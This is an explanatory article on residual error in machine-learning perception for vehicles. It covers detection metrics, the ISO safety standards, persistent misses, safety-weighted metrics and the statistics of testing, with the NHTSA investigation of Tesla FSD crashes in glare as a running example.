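# Residual error in machine-learning perception and how systems compensate for it

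## What residual perception error is and why it is handled outside the model

A machine-learning perception component is the part of a vehicle, aircraft or train that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, which might include a car 40 metres ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb or the edges of a runway. Engineers produce it by training a model on labelled examples, because nobody can write down rules that pick a pedestrian out of millions of pixels. However carefully developers train, test and improve the component, it still makes some mistakes, which are called its residual error. Developers handle these mistakes partly through the rest of the system, which can refuse to operate in bad conditions, compare several sensors, check perception while it runs, or slow down and stop.

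A camera-based system that follows the car ahead without trouble in clear light can lose it in the glare of a low sun. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and that a human driver has to supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that NHTSA found while reviewing Tesla's answers, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA reports no broken camera or computer, though it does not rule one out, and its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still calls the defect "alleged". But a system can miss a car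 in this way even when every part works as designed.

### What a detector puts out

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around something), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers need two thresholds to decide which detections count as correct when compared with boxes drawn by hand.

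One threshold applies to position. Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the area that the detector's box A shares with the hand-drawn box B, divided by the area that the two cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the box sits 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 6,000/14,000, or 0.43. Whether these offsets count as errors depends on the chosen matching rule. With the common threshold of 0.5, the 20-pixel offset passes as a correct detection and the 40-pixel offset fails. The failure counts as both a miss, because the real car has no acceptable box, and a false detection, because the detector's box matches nothing, even though the detector roughly located the car.

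The other threshold applies to confidence, and the system discards every entry that scores below it. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency-vehicle lights affect detectors, includes two images from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. SSD, a detector from the research literature rather than Tesla's own software, gives a vehicle a confidence of 0.98 with the emergency lights off and 0.03 with them on. Any ordinary threshold would discard the second detection, and the system would miss the vehicle. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would keep the detection, but would probably also let through many false ones, which are dangerous too if they make the car brake hard. The effect comes from flashing lamps rather than the sun and appears mainly in the dark, so this example is related to the glare problem but doesn't measure it.

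A high confidence score does not guarantee a correct prediction. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that deep neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

### Why error remains after training

Training data are finite and can't cover every combination of road conditions. Ten conditions (sun angle, rain, road surface, a pedestrian's clothing and so on) with five levels each give almost ten million combinations. Nobody collects labelled images of all of them, so the model has to interpolate, and nothing guarantees that it does so well. Large datasets can also miss rare objects entirely. If an object appears in one image in a million, a random collection of a million images has a better than one-in-three chance of not containing it. Training usually minimises an average error, so a model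 can do very well by that measure while doing badly on rare cases.

Some errors start before the model receives any data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-looking sensors, lists strong sunlight and flare as causes of saturation, which obscures the signal and makes targets disappear. A saturated pixel reads its maximum value regardless of what is behind the light. If all the pixels that should show a car are saturated, no amount of training will let the model recover the car from that frame.

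Obstruction has a similar effect. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a real-road test at 25 mph in which a person stood in front of part of a stop sign. The predictions initially agreed that there was no sign, and this detection failure put the test vehicle in an unsafe condition.

Annotators also make mistakes, such as overlooking a distant cyclist or drawing a box too loosely, and the model learns from the faulty labels. The same mistakes in the test data make the measured error too high or too low.

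The world also changes after training stops. Dario and colleagues separate two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different because of weather, lighting or a new camera. In a semantic shift, the content itself is new, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle. Looking out for novel inputs would not catch all residual error. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work by Guerin and others in which models handled some unfamiliar inputs correctly and failed on some familiar ones.

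Better models and sensors are still worth pursuing. Tesla has said publicly that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. If that is right, the technique reduces a whole class of misses at the source. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which cars, and in July the agency asked for the test results. Even after a large improvement, developers cannot establish that the error is gone. Dario and colleagues note that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot fully specify the task, and without a full specification developers have nothing complete to check the model against. The damage a given error does also depends on factors outside the model that a system designer can change, such as the vehicle's speed and whether it carries another sensor.

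### Faults, functional insufficiencies and output insufficiencies

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) each cover a different part of this subject for road vehicles. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake that makes the software depart from its specification. The standard assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended.

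With learned perception that assumption breaks down. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, therefore deals with hazards from systems that are free of such faults. Among the causes ISO lists is a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly, and it singles out machine learning as a field where such causes matter. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary from an industry association for vehicle-testing standards, gives a damaged camera as an example of what falls outside the standard. What falls inside is a functional insufficiency, which can take two forms:

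- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the case of a motorway system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out.
- A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a detector that finds too few of the obstacles in front of it.

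ISO covers perception insufficiencies in a separate standard because they call for different measures than faults do. It concedes that a detector that misses cars could also be considered badly made, which would make the problem a systematic fault like any other. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the separation forces developers to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and that ISO 26262 gives them no evident way to validate a safety concept when the sensors are noisy. This criticism seems fair, since a real vehicle has faults and insufficiencies at the same time, and the distinction makes no difference to a passenger in a crash.

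The term "output insufficiency" is narrower. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as the output of a single system element when some circumstance activates that element's insufficiency. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800; ISO, 2024) applies the term to AI elements and covers the risk from their output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

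| Term | Example with a forward camera | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A circuit in the image sensor fails | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector finds too few vehicles in low sun | ISO 21448 |
| Output insufficiency of an AI element | The list of objects lacks the car ahead | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Different parts of a single product can fall under different standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and a conventional pre-processing step that feeds it under ISO 26262, even when both are in the same AI system. BSI, the British standards body, draws a similar line in its worked example of a traffic-sign detector. It covers errors caused by the detector's insufficiencies and assumes that hardware failures and systematic faults in the computer running the detector are handled separately.

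### From triggering condition to harm

An insufficiency can exist in a vehicle for years without causing harm, because it takes effect only when a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition, activates it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, trace the steps from insufficiency to harm for an object detector whose detection rate is too low. The triggering condition is a stopped vehicle with an unusual appearance, perhaps in bad weather. The detector misses it, and this miss is the output insufficiency. The car then fails to brake, which is hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. The hazard is the potential for a collision, and the situation becomes a hazardous event when a vehicle is standing in the lane ahead. Harm follows unless the driver brakes or the vehicle in front moves off.

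Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main criticism of ISO 21448 is that this chain does not properly account for time. A single missed frame is usually harmless. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) should detect a stationary vehicle 80 metres ahead. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 62.5 metres to stop, so it can miss the vehicle for 0.7 seconds and still stop in time. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 39 metres and can miss the vehicle for about 1.6 seconds. After that, it hits the vehicle even if the next frame detects it. (Delays in the brakes and computer would shorten both times.) Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore describe dangerous errors as patterns, such as the total time without a detection during one approach, whether in one long gap or several short ones.

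They also separate the conditions that affect the sensor from those that affect the outcome. An obstacle's colour changes the camera image but not how a failure to brake leads to a crash. Road friction affects how that failure leads to a crash but not the image, and the obstacle's presence affects both. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that under ISO 21448 developers have to account for the dependence between the two groups, which simply multiplying their probabilities would ignore. For example, low sun can coincide with commuter traffic, so the camera is at its worst when there are many cars to hit.

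*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines "hazardous behaviour", the middle link in the chain, and that any attempt to piece together a definition is circular because the terms it would need already depend on hazardous behaviour. This matters because somebody has to decide whether half a second without braking is hazardous, and the standards provide no definition for deciding. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's patterns are one way to fill this gap, but they require working out the limits scenario by scenario.

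### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Area 1 scenarios are known and not hazardous, area 2 known and hazardous, area 3 unknown and hazardous, and area 4 unknown and not hazardous. If a detector misses cars in low sun and nobody has noticed, driving in low sun belongs to area 3. It moves to area 2 once somebody notices, and a better sensor or a rule against operating in low sun can then move it to area 1.

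For area 2, the developer's task is to make the hazardous behaviour less probable. For area 3, it is to show, by verification and validation, that the probability of meeting a scenario from that area is acceptably small, which is difficult because nobody can list those scenarios. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, finds that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but no metric for the size of the hazardous set. The borders between the four areas are also less clear with a learned detector, because two drives that a person would describe in the same words can differ by enough pixels that the detector misses an object in only one of them.

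### The operational design domain and the measures around the model

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Dario and colleagues trace the term to road vehicles, where it applies to the automated driving system and covers conditions such as weather, geography and time of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for aircraft and applies it to the individual "AI/ML constituent". A runway detector can therefore have its own ODD, which engineers may define by image properties such as brightness, contrast and where the runway can appear in the picture. The detector's ODD need not match the ODD of the whole system. For example, "daylight" is a sensible limit for a whole vehicle, but it includes both an overcast noon and a low sun straight ahead, which produce very different images. The limits of an ODD also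 don't separate safe conditions from unsafe ones, because a system may work well outside its ODD and its detector can fail inside it.

Measures outside the model interrupt the chain at different points. Operating limits keep the triggering condition away from the insufficiency. For example, a system that never drives into low sun cannot miss a car there. If the condition occurs anyway, an ODD monitor detects during operation that glare, rain or dust has exceeded the limit. Redundant sensors act on the output insufficiency, as when radar may detect a car that the camera missed in time for the vehicle to brake. Monitors on the model act at the same point by flagging inputs that are unlike the training data (out-of-distribution monitors) or on which the model is probably wrong (out-of-model-scope monitors). Once a problem is detected, fallback prevents the hazardous behaviour or the harm by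 handing control to the driver or bringing the vehicle to a stable state such as a safe stop.

This kind of fallback depends on the alert coming in time. In the FSD crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

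## How the remaining error is measured

Developers measure a detector by running it on labelled images that they kept out of its training and counting the mistakes. Two ratios summarise the count. If TP is the number of correct detections (true positives), FP the number of false detections (false positives) and FN the number of misses (false negatives), then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

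Precision is the share of a detector's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If a detector is tested on 1,000 cars and returns 950 boxes, 900 of them correct, its precision is about 0.95 and its recall is 0.90, so its miss rate is 10%.

Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold, so one detector can produce many pairs of values. Benchmark designers usually condense these pairs into average precision (AP), which *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) defines as the area under the precision-recall curve for one class of object. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. A vehicle uses only one threshold at a time, though, and mAP doesn't show how the detector performs at that threshold.

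The measured error rate also depends on the unit of counting. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran the widely used detector YOLOv8 on 2,693 photographs with 10,777 labelled people, and it found 64.3% of them. (These are general photographs from the COCO collection, so the figure doesn't carry over to driving.) For the monitor they were building, they counted a whole photograph as failed if the detector missed anybody in it, which is a much stricter count because the photographs contain four people on average. A detector that finds 90% of people would fail 34% of four-person photographs if its misses were independent. Neither percentage measures how often a vehicle behaves dangerously.

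### Why benchmark averages do not give a hazard rate

Every miss lowers recall by the same amount, whether the missed object is a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane or a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course, two cases that Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compare in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, list speed, orientation, distance, size and the damage a collision could do as reasons why objects differ in importance.

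Gamerdinger and colleagues describe a simulated scene in which a car approaches an intersection and its perception misses one vehicle, which is coming from the left and about to collide with it. Over 28 frames, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because perception finds most of the other vehicles.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) measures detection error by its effect on the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. For each of 1,440 recorded driving moments, the experimenters gave a planner the objects that a low-compute detector would report, then those that a fuller detector would report. Of about 18.5 objects in the image on average, the low-compute detector reported 5.4 and the fuller one 7.7. Switching detectors changed the planner's safety penalty in only 45 of the 1,440 moments, and in only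 6 once the experimenters removed false detections. Nearly all the additional objects detected made no difference to that planner at that moment. The experimenters treated each moment separately, so their result doesn't cover objects that a detector misses for several seconds.

Errors also cluster in particular conditions. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, ran the lidar detector CenterPoint on nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. The detector missed about a third of the vehicles overall, but 3.1% of those within 10 metres and 79.3% of those between 50 and 54 metres. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many distant vehicles the recordings contain. Error rates can also vary with weather and lighting, but developers only see this if they know which conditions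 to separate.

### Misses that persist from frame to frame

Because the danger comes mainly from long gaps, their probability matters more than the miss rate. Take a detector that misses a car in 1% of frames, and suppose that ten misses in a row (one second at ten frames per second) are dangerous. If the frames were independent, the probability of ten successive misses would be 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which no fleet would ever experience. But the glare or dark paint that caused one miss is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If a miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability becomes

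0.01 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4%. The miss rate is still 1%, but the misses now come in runs that last ten frames on average. This is also only the probability for one particular set of ten frames. A car that stays in view for five seconds gives such a run many places to start, and the probability of at least one rises to about 2%.

Real detectors are probably closer to the second case. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a learned detector tends to repeat its errors on similar inputs, and consecutive frames are very similar. In their example, a detector lost a car for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb lidar light. A tracker, software that links detections over time, then has to estimate the probability that the car still exists. If its initial estimate is 99.9% and it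 treats the misses as independent events with a probability of 5% each, the estimate falls to 11%, and the tracker would stop tracking a real car. If it allows for persistent errors, the estimate falls only to 87.5%.

Gaps can be much longer. Kaul and colleagues found a car in the vehicle's own lane that a detector missed for 38 labelled frames, or 19 seconds, since nuScenes has two labelled frames per second. They counted a car as missed if its detection was more than 2 metres off, so the detector may have roughly located it for some of that time.

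The rest of the vehicle determines how long a gap in detection must be to become dangerous. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. For that vehicle, developers need the probability of 14 misses in a row, which they cannot work out from recall alone. *The missing link* (2021) proposes that developers write an explicit formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. The formula can differ between conditions because the relationship between these probabilities can change. The method also covers other errors. For example, if a detector repeatedly puts an oncoming car in the wrong place, the system can misjudge the car's speed and turn left in front of it.

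Simulations also suggest that the length of the gaps matters more than their total. In the car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the share of runs without a collision rose with the detection frequency up to about 75% and then levelled off, while the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. *Following the Flow* (2026), a study of small-object detection, reports the longest gap as a share of the time the object is present. This makes short and long appearances comparable, but calculating braking requires the gap in seconds.

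### Safety-weighted metrics

A safety-weighted metric gives more weight to errors that could cause harm. Kaul and colleagues do this by converting each error into the driving effort it could demand. For a miss, they calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake if it reacted to the object from that frame on. If the object keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

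where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 25 m/s needs 4.3 m/s² if it reacts at 80 metres and 7.4 m/s² if it reacts at 50 metres. The highest value during the miss becomes its score, and 4 m/s² or more counts as critical. The score for a false detection is the speed that the car would lose by braking for nothing, added up for as long as the false object persists.

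When these scores were applied to three detection systems on nuScenes and a second driving dataset, Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the critical thresholds. For cars on nuScenes, a system combining lidar and camera produced far fewer false objects than one of the lidar systems (3,440 against 36,239) but more critical misses (919 against 696). This is not a fair ranking of the systems, because they all ran at the same confidence threshold, which doesn't mean the same thing for differently calibrated detectors.

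The absolute numbers are even less certain. Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues check whether a collision with the object is physically possible, and their main check is deliberately generous. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path. A stricter check reduced the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47, although it may overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would make possible. Because the count changes by a factor of about 60 depending on the check, it can't serve as a hazard rate. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not for certification.

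There is some evidence that such metrics predict crashes better than mAP does. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely several metrics track the collision rate of a simulated vehicle. The correlation is 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for the paper's own score, which penalises boxes that leave part of an object uncovered or place it too far away. The researchers also added a related measure to the training of SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and plans the vehicle's path. Its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though its general detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. A high correlation helps developers choose between detectors, but not estimate how many failures to expect per hour.

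Any single score also depends on the weights its designers chose. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply the urgency of each missed object by the likely severity of a collision, then weight the worst object 16 times and the second worst 4 times as heavily as the rest. On 4,995 frames from 159 simulated accidents, mean recall was 0.950 and the mean object score was 0.697 out of 1. They simulated the lidar detector statistically, so these results show how the metric behaves but don't measure the safety of any real detector.

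*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) avoids such weights by counting events in simulated drives. It covers 155 routes, each driven three times, and counts the braking episodes the vehicle missed, the times it braked hard unnecessarily and the drives with a preventable collision. An episode counts as missed only if the vehicle never brakes during it, so one bad frame is not enough to cause a miss. This is close to counting failed encounters, which a failure rate requires.

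### Perception error models

Rare failures take a very large number of simulated encounters to count, and rendering realistic camera images or lidar data for all of them is slow. A perception error model skips this step. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines it as

PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the true state of the surroundings and ε is the error that perception adds. The simulator already knows where every car is. The model deletes some cars and shifts others, and the planner has to drive with the result. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* concentrates on three classes of error: random jumps, measurement noise and bias within fixed bounds.

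Researchers have used such models to estimate how often automatic emergency braking fails. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) reports that they also argue photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the model reproduces the key characteristics and probabilities of the errors. This is hard to do because the model has to match the timing of the errors as well as their frequency. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) makes persistence a setting, so the simulator can draw a new error every cycle or one error for a whole run. The experimenters can also delay the perceived positions by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds. At a closing speed of 25 m/s, the longer delay makes a car appear 14.5 metres from its actual position.

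Zhu and Feng tested how much the pattern of misses matters. They trained a model called MIDAR to predict which vehicles CenterPoint would miss, using the positions and sizes of the vehicles around it. They then simulated a real intersection in Singapore where 3% of the vehicles were automated and shared what they detected with an adaptive traffic signal. They ran ten one-hour simulations for each version of perception:

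| Simulated perception | Average delay per vehicle |
|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 58.1 s |
| Random misses, at CenterPoint's miss rate for each distance | 63.6 s |
| Misses predicted by MIDAR | 76.8 s |

The second and third versions detected similar numbers of vehicles on average, so Zhu and Feng attribute the difference between them to the pattern of missed vehicles. A truck in front of an automated car can hide the same stretch of road for many frames, and the signal then operates as if that stretch were empty. Random misses, by contrast, leave gaps that the next frame usually fills.

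This test alone cannot show that MIDAR's pattern of misses is the right one, because it includes no real detector. In a second test, on a simulated motorway, Zhu and Feng ran CenterPoint on simulated lidar data and used its detections to reconstruct the vehicles' paths. The average position error of these paths was within 0.2% of the same figure when MIDAR was used instead, whereas random misses underestimated it by 10%. The study measured traffic delay and reconstruction error, not crashes, and MIDAR imitates only misses, not false detections or position errors. Even so, the study is good evidence that a simulation with the right miss rate can give inaccurate results.

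### From failed encounters to failures per hour

An encounter is one complete meeting with an object or situation that the system has to perceive. The system fails it if the errors last long enough, at the wrong moment, to cause hazardous behaviour. Once developers have an estimate of this probability for each condition, they can calculate a failure rate:

failures per hour = sum over conditions of (encounters per hour × probability of failing an encounter)

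*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses a sum of this kind over speed ranges. For each range, it combines the share of driving time, the probability of a potentially dangerous traffic situation, and the rate of perception errors. It assumes the same rate of misses at every speed to keep the calculation simple, but notes that this may not hold in practice.

An illustrative example shows what a single average can hide. The numbers are invented, and the encounter rates are averages over all driving hours:

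| Condition | Encounters per hour | Probability of failing one | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 10 | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Fog | 0.1 | 10^-3 | 10^-4 |

The total is 1.1 × 10^-4 failures per hour, or one in about 9,000 hours. Fog accounts for 1% of the encounters but 91% of the failures. A tenfold improvement in clear weather would reduce the total by only 8%, while the same improvement in fog would reduce it by 82%. But on a benchmark with the same mix of conditions, the clear-weather improvement would probably look far more impressive, because it affects 99% of the data.

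### How much testing a claim needs

The probabilities in the example would have to come from tests, and a good system will often finish a test without failing at all. That doesn't show that its failure probability is zero. If the true probability is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

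n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If p were larger than 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests would finish without a failure.

To support the claim of 10^-6 in clear weather, a developer therefore needs 3 million encounters without a failure. At ten per hour, that is 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous driving. A hundred test cars driving nonstop would need about four months. The system would also have to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure probability of exactly 10^-6, it would pass only 5% of the time, and with 10^-7, it would pass 74% of the time. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million encounters.

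Supporting a failure rate of at most 10^-3 per fog encounter takes only 3,000 encounters without a failure, but at 0.1 encounters per hour, collecting them would take 30,000 hours of ordinary driving. Developers who already know that fog matters can save most of that time by driving where it is common.

Targets for whole vehicles are even stricter. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites an argument that safety-critical failures should occur at a rate of about 10^-9 per hour, and a separate requirement of 10^7 hours between perception failures that could lead to unsafe behaviour. By the rule of three, demonstrating the perception target alone requires 30 million hours without a failure, which would take a thousand cars driving non-stop more than three years. Demonstrating the vehicle target in the same way would take them more than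 300 years.

Testing redundant subsystems separately could in principle reduce the amount of test data needed, because each one only has to meet a weaker target. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates that even in the best case, developers would need 36.9 billion frames for two subsystems and about 5 billion for three. At ten frames per second, 5 billion frames is about 140,000 hours. The best case rests on choices the paper calls problematic, and the saving depends on the subsystems' errors being almost uncorrelated.

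### What breaks the rule of three

The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the encounters are independent. Counting frames instead of encounters can give a badly wrong result. By the rule of three, 300 independent frames without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1%, since the detector with the 1% miss rate would pass such a test only 5% of the time. But if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, that detector passes 73% of the time, because its misses are concentrated in a few long runs and 300 frames often fall between them. Whole encounters can also depend on each other, for instance when test cars pass the same parked vehicles every day.

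Labelling errors distort the count of failures. If reviewers overlook half of the failures, a test with no recorded failure supports only a bound of 6/n. The problem is worse if the reference labels come from another automatic detector that also performs poorly in fog, since both may miss the same car, in which case nobody will record a failure. Labelling errors can also make successes look like failures. If this happens in one of every 100,000 successful encounters, a test of 3 million encounters will produce about 30 false failures. Engineers then have to check each apparent failure, and they have an incentive to dismiss real ones as labelling errors too.

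The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. With the mix from the example, 3 million encounters would include about 30,000 in fog, with about 30 failures among them. A developer who collected all 3 million in a dry region might see no failures and would learn nothing about fog. Drawing the test data from the same source as the training data doesn't solve this because, as Dario and colleagues note, inputs can lie inside the operational design domain and still differ from the training data.

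Finally, the count applies to one version of the software. Retraining a detector on more images of fog may correct some misses there and create new ones in situations the old version handled well. Strictly speaking, the developer has to restart the count from zero. A company that released an update every month and tested each one for 300,000 hours would need about 410 cars driving around the clock. Engineers can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on old sensor recordings, which shows whether it would have detected the same objects. But the old version controlled the car in those recordings, and if the new one had braked earlier or later, the rest of the encounter would have looked different.

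## How the conditions that trigger errors are found before release

Developers can measure a failure rate for fog only if they already suspect that fog matters. Under clause 7 of ISO 21448, they therefore search for possible triggering conditions that affect the sensors, the actuators and the planning algorithms, consider foreseeable misuse, and judge whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that the standard allows them to use field experience, such as data from crash recorders. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes one attempt to sort triggers into five groups: the environment, the road and its surroundings, communication and other interference, other road users, and the behaviour of the vehicle itself.

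*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a test scenario as a triggering condition combined with an operational situation. Low sun, for example, becomes testable once engineers add a stopped car, a distance and a speed. Engineers usually begin by asking experts, because this needs no test data, and then search recorded and simulated drives for triggering conditions the experts missed.

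### Guideword checklists

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s as a structured way of imagining what could go wrong. A team divides a system into elements, lists each element's parameters and combines every parameter with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". In an example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the element is a valve, the parameter is flow and the guideword is "too much". The team then discusses what could cause too much flow and what would result. The standard method has no guidewords for the tasks of an automated vehicle, according to the same paper.

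*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) adapted the HAZOP method to computer vision. It starts from a general description of how a scene becomes an image. The parameters for a light source, for example, include number, position, area, colour, intensity and beam width (AIT, 2014). Combining the guide word "more" with intensity suggests a light that saturates the sensor, while combining it with number suggests several overlapping shadows. Nine vision experts worked through such combinations for a year. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger offer the result as an open catalogue of more than 900 hazards, which engineers can use as a checklist for their test data.

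There is some evidence that the checklist identifies real difficulties, at least for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) applied a version of the checklist to five stereo datasets and ran nine algorithms on them. The images containing listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones. This kind of test can't identify hazards missing from the list.

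According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the result of a HAZOP depends heavily on who takes part. The method can also produce more combinations than any team can discuss. Eight parameters and ten guidewords give 80 prompts for a single element, and ten such elements give 800 prompts and about 320,000 pairs of prompts. Experts also overlook conditions that are ordinary elsewhere. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, gives the example of Volvo's large-animal detection system, which failed to detect kangaroos in Australia because of the way they move.

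### Fault trees and systems-theoretic process analysis

To build a fault tree, engineers start from an unwanted event and trace its possible causes back through the system's design. An OR gate means any one of several causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. The output is a list of the combinations of causes that lead to the event, with a probability if the engineers know the probabilities of the individual causes.

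Suppose a car hits a stopped car only if both its driver-assistance system and its driver fail to brake. If the system's camera misses the stopped car in one of 1,000 encounters and the driver fails to react in one of 100, multiplying gives one collision in 100,000 encounters, assuming the two failures are independent. But if all the misses happen in low sun, when the driver also struggles to see and fails to react one time in ten, the correct figure is one in 10,000. Adee criticizes fault trees for assuming independence, and failure mode and effects analysis, a related method, for considering only one failure at a time.

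Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with a diagram of who controls what and which feedback they use. Engineers list the commands that would be dangerous for a controller to give, withhold or mistime, and then look for reasons it might do so. In an example from ISO 21448 that Adee reproduces, an automated motorway pilot does not brake before a collision because it fails to detect that one is imminent. The causes listed include a blocked or badly mounted sensor and position data that arrive too late because the vehicle's data network is busy.

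STPA can find dangerous interactions between parts that all work, and it produces causal scenarios for engineers to test. But it doesn't estimate how likely those scenarios are, and experts still have to identify the triggers themselves. For example, an engineer can draw the control diagram correctly and still not think of a car transporter whose load looks like several separate cars.

### Bayesian networks

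A Bayesian network adds probabilities to the experts' account of causes. Each node is a variable, such as the weather or whether the detector misses a car, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete situation:

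P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Adee built such a network for a test car with four lidars on its roof. In the network, weather influences the road surface and the illumination, which both influence reflections. Reflections influence misses, as do occlusion (another object hides the car being detected) and truncation (part of that car lies outside the sensor's field of view). Experts drew the arrows between these factors, and the probabilities came from labelled recordings.

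The network also works backwards, from an observed error to its likely cause. In a smaller example, Adee has experts estimate how often the lidar performs badly and how often it then detects a car. The example does not contain a simple "miss". Its nearest equivalent is the absence of a certain detection, which also covers cases where the experts consider the outcome unknown. The probability that the lidar was performing badly, given that it produced no certain detection, is

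P(low | no certain detection) = 0.70 × 0.322 / 0.60 ≈ 0.376

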